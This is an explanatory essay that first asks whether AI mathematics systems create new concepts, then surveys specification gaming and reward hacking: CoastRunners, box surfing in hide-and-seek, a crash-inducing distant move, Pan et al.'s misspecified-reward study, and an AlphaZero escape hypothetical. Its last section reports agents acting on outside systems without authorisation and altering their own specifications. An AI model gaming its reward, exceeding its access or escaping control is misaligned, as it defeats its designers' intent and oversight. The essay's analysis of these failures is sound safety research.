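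Lean will accept a definition of "blue numbers" as the primes whose digits add up to 17, and endless theorems about them. Its checks don't show that congruences matter more. Cao and Yang distinguish this problem from delayed verification, as in a drug trial, where people know what success would look like but have to wait for the result. The standard for judging a new concept may not exist yet.

A test based on the mathematical problems of 1545 might have discarded complex numbers. That year, Gerolamo Cardano used square roots of negative numbers and called the result as refined as it was useless. In 1572, Rafael Bombelli used them to solve x³ = 15x + 4. The standard formula gives a sum of two cube roots that contain √−121. Bombelli showed that these cube roots equal 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, which add up to the ordinary solution, 4.

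Cao and Yang rank systems by how much of the frame they can change. They put AlphaEvolve and programs that work with a proof checker on the second-lowest of four levels, because these systems improve their answers but not their concepts or tests. DreamCoder is one level higher, and no system is on the top level. The results published since then mostly fit this ranking, because people chose the problems. Contest setters wrote AlphaProof's problems, Erdős posed the unit-distance problem, and Navier–Stokes was already famous. The October release may contain exceptions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against expert opinion. They suspect that the model posed them, and OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked.

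There is less evidence of new concepts. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that the unit-distance disproof has already inspired further work. This is the company's own assessment, and others could build on the proof without adopting a new concept from it. The mathematicians quoted by Infobae and Hindustan Times discuss whether the proofs are correct and readable, but none names a new concept that others have taken up.

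### Most mathematicians also work on stated problems

One objection is that this standard is too strict, since most human mathematicians wouldn't meet it either. Supervisors give students their problems, and Andrew Wiles became famous in the 1990s for proving a claim that Pierre de Fermat had made in the seventeenth century. A stated problem can also lead to a new concept. Évariste Galois developed the idea of a group, now used throughout mathematics, while working on the old question of which equations can be solved using roots. So the source of a question is weak evidence of whether the answer contains anything new.

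This reply removes one reason for ranking machines below people, but it doesn't show that the machines have produced anything like groups. Mathematicians took decades after Galois's death to appreciate his idea, and the October manuscripts are only weeks old. Mathematicians also have to understand a proof before they can reuse its ideas, so unreadable manuscripts are an obstacle. Terence Tao, whom Willison quotes, adds that a rumour about a promising problem can now attract so much AI effort that the original project never reaches its full potential. He fears researchers will stop sharing promising directions.

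A developer could measure part of the vocabulary gap without waiting decades. The system would add its own definitions to a Lean library and attempt new problems with and without them, using the same amount of compute. If the definitions helped it solve more problems and shortened the proofs by more than the definitions' own length, it would meet both of Cao and Yang's conditions. The test would miss any definition whose value depends on problems that nobody has thought of yet.

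## Programs that exploit the gap between the written task and the intended one

AlphaProof can train for days on one problem, and nobody expects it to do anything except look for a proof. A commenter on the forum LessWrong asked whether a program like AlphaZero, if people kept training it on Go, would eventually decide to break out into the physical world to get more computing power.

The commenter thought AlphaZero could become vastly better than any human at Go without escaping. With enough computation it might stumble on a sequence of moves that crashed the program. The commenter expected crashes long before any escape, but suspected that either would take too much computation to matter, and considered the deciding factor to be how bounded the task is.

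The comment appeared under Rohin Shah's summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which argues that collections of specialised systems could provide everything people want from a single superintelligent agent. Drexler maintains that strong optimisation narrows a system if its task is bounded in space, time and scope, and its developers penalise resource use and side effects. A race car can't carry a load of passengers, because anything that helped it do so would slow it down. Similarly, an efficient translation program won't be able to plan a vehicle's route, because that ability would use computation without improving translations.

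### What AlphaZero can observe, affect and learn from

AlphaZero's network receives a board position but no information about the processor it runs on or the number of simulations it may use. Drexler argues that information missing from a system's inputs, in both training and use, will also be missing from its outputs. Inference can fill in only some of what is missing, since nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from knowing physics without any language.

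AlphaZero's actions are just as limited. On a 19×19 board, it can place a stone on one of 361 points or pass, and the game software uses that choice only to work out the next position.

More compute would help AlphaZero win, but no move brings it more compute, so training never has a successful example to reinforce. Even a sequence of moves that crashed the software would probably leave an unfinished game with no result to learn from. This reason is stronger than the commenter's because it holds however much training an escape would take, though it assumes the software works as described.

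Shah objected that people mostly worry about agents that learn or plan while in use. AlphaZero does plan during a game, but its plans contain only moves. The argument is much weaker for a system whose plans people carry out. Another participant, Wei Dai, asked why a planning service with limited time and resources couldn't respond to a request for a cancer cure with a plan that caused human extinction. Shah thought people could find and fix such problems more easily in a plan than in an agent, but admitted he couldn't really say why.

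Drexler warns that systems that learn to act flexibly in the world bring special risks, and he doesn't claim that every system will be as contained as AlphaZero. In his follow-up post, *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, he anticipates that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge relatively easily.

### A boat that never finishes and a move that is too far away

A program can meet its objective as written without achieving the outcome its designers intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this behaviour "specification gaming".

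OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The researchers wanted it to finish the race quickly, but they rewarded it with the game's score, which comes from hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. More training on this reward could make the circling more efficient, but it would give the agent no incentive to finish the race.

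More examples come from digital evolution, in which a computer copies programs with random changes and keeps those that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers. One is similar to the crash that the LessWrong commenter imagined. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One entry, an evolved neural network, could choose squares extremely far away. When it did, its opponents' programs tried to enlarge their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

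The network needed no information about memory, because evolution kept whatever won. The same tactic wouldn't work in AlphaZero's training, where the board has a fixed size, both players run in the same software, and a crash doesn't count as a win for either.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes teams of hiders and seekers trained in a simulated space with walls, ramps and movable boxes. At each step, the hiders get 1 point if no seeker can see any of them and lose 1 point otherwise, while the seekers get the reverse. For the first 40 per cent of a game, the seekers can't move and nobody scores. An agent can move, turn, grab an object or lock it in place, but it gets no reward for using objects.

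Unlike the agents trained in XLand, these played a single game, with the layout varied at random. Their strategies developed in six stages:

1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to get over the walls.
4. About 10 million games later, the hiders took the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building.
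5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.
6. The hiders learned to lock every box before they started building.

Agents can ride a box, or "box surf", because the simulator lets them move by applying a force to themselves even when they aren't touching the ground. If an agent grabs the box it is standing on and pushes itself forward, the box moves too. The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. OpenAI says the agents used some strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

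Packt Hub lists other exploits from the same project. Hiders used a flaw in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. When the reward included no penalty for leaving the area, hiders in rare cases took a box and kept running with it.

This progression required large-scale training. The standard set-up used 64,000 short stretches of play for each update of the network, and runs with 16,000 or fewer never reached the fourth stage within the number of games allowed. But Baker and colleagues call the space of strategies "inherently bounded" and doubt that the agents would get past six stages without changes to the environment.

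The researchers also tested whether the agents' skills were useful outside the game by training them further on five new tasks. On three of these, which involved remembering places, locking boxes in order or moving boxes to marked sites, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than agents trained from scratch. On a task that required building a shelter around an object, they reached the same final score but learned slightly more slowly, even though they had built shelters in millions of games. So the extra compute produced new behaviour within hide-and-seek, but little of it carried over to other tasks.

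### When exploits appear

There is no typical stage of training at which exploits appear:

| System | Exploit | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-braking controller | Forces too large for the simulator to store, which it sometimes recorded as zero | Almost immediately |
| Program repair | Deleting the files that held the correct answers | After several generations |
| Hide-and-seek | Box surfing | After 380 million games |
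| Electronic circuit | Using unintended physical effects in the chip | Within 5,000 generations |
| CoastRunners | Circling in the lagoon | Not reported |
| Five-in-a-row | Naming a distant square | Not reported |

When a program finds an exploit probably depends on how easily random variation produces it and whether the first steps towards it are rewarded. A controller can apply an enormous force by accident. Box surfing takes several coordinated actions, and the seekers had less need for it until the hiders began to lock the ramps away. A short training run without exploits is therefore weak evidence that a longer one will have none.

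### Whether more capable programs exploit more

Collections of anecdotes can't show how common exploits are, because researchers remember the striking ones. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) therefore studied exploits systematically, using nine flawed rewards they built for simulations of traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks on the flawed reward, or proxy, and measured their performance on the true reward. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

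For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In one simulation, the network controls a car joining a motorway. The true goal is a short average journey time, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, while larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, which can raise the average speed. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If merging slows everyone to 80 km/h, the average speed is 80. If the waiting car stays put and the others do 100, the average is 95, even though the waiting car never completes its journey.

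Other measures of capability gave similar results. When Pan and colleagues let the cars control their acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In Riverraid, they tested a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying. They class this proxy as harmless, but longer training on it raised the true reward at first and then lowered it.

A model from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps to explain how a proxy can work well for a weak program and badly for a strong one. It concerns language models trained on a reward estimated from people's preferences, and writes that reward as

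r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is a feature that earns reward without making the answer better, and α is the weight on q. Suppose α is 0.7. A good answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.2 gets a reward of 0.69, while a worse one with q = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.72. If a program's search finds only answers with s near 0.2, choosing the highest reward also means choosing the best answer. A more thorough search will find the worse answer and prefer it.

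However, capability doesn't always lead to exploits. In another Riverraid test, the proxy rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane safely at the start. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested models on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce exploits through reinforcement learning. When they instead trained models on examples of exploits, GPT-OSS models carried the tendency over to other problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. A model's design or earlier training therefore matters, as well as the amount of compute.

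### Which frame the program stayed inside

Both sides of the dispute about formal systems can cite these cases. Someone who thinks a program can't go beyond its rules will say that box surfing follows from the simulator's rules, and that the seekers only searched for ways to do the task as written. Someone on the other side will say that nobody had thought of box surfing, and that it appeared only because the researchers kept training the agents.

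Box surfing can be described both as breaking the rules and as an ordinary sequence of moves, because the game the designers intended differs from the one they programmed. In the intended game, seekers walk on the ground and a ramp locked at the edge is out of play. The program lets an agent push itself along wherever it is standing, including on top of a box.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that whether such a behaviour counts as a success depends on what is being evaluated. In one example, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead, which shows that the learning algorithm can maximise a reward but is no use to someone who wants stacked blocks. They put the flipped block on the same spectrum as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which surprised experts and helped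 to win the game, and say that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of novelty apart.

The evolved circuit is harder to fit into a formal system. The engineer Adrian Thompson evolved connections on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish two frequencies. Lehman and colleagues report that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature. It also got worse when Thompson disabled components that weren't connected to the main circuit, apparently because they affected it electromagnetically. Haugeland's definition requires that nothing outside a formal system affect it, so a formal description of the chip as a set of logical components would leave out part of what made the circuit work. Evolution could use those physical effects because Thompson scored each circuit on a real chip. AlphaZero's hardware has physical side effects too, but they don't influence which moves training favours.

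The formal view becomes untestable if its defenders can expand the frame after the fact, for example by saying that the real frame was the physics of the chip. The reply that every result was implicit in a program's rules is equally untestable. Limiting the frame to what the designers intended is the opposite mistake, because any bug would then make a program look open-ended, even an overflow that random variation finds almost at once.

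In a fairer test, researchers would list, before training, everything the program can observe, everything its actions can affect and everything that determines its score. A complete list drawn up from the code would cover circling in the lagoon and box surfing. A list would cover the move to the distant square only if it included the opponents' memory as well as the rules of five-in-a-row. A list that described the chip only as logic would not cover Thompson's circuit.

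### Agents with tools

Such a list is much harder to write for a general agent that can browse the internet and run programs. With these tools, the agent can affect other people's computers and software, and observe whatever it can read there. In 2026, developers reported that agents under test had acted on real outside systems without authorisation. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world, unlike one in a sealed simulator, may be able to alter its own specification, because the specification is stored on a computer or in somebody's head. A general agent may also be able to observe and obtain computing power, which AlphaZero can't do.
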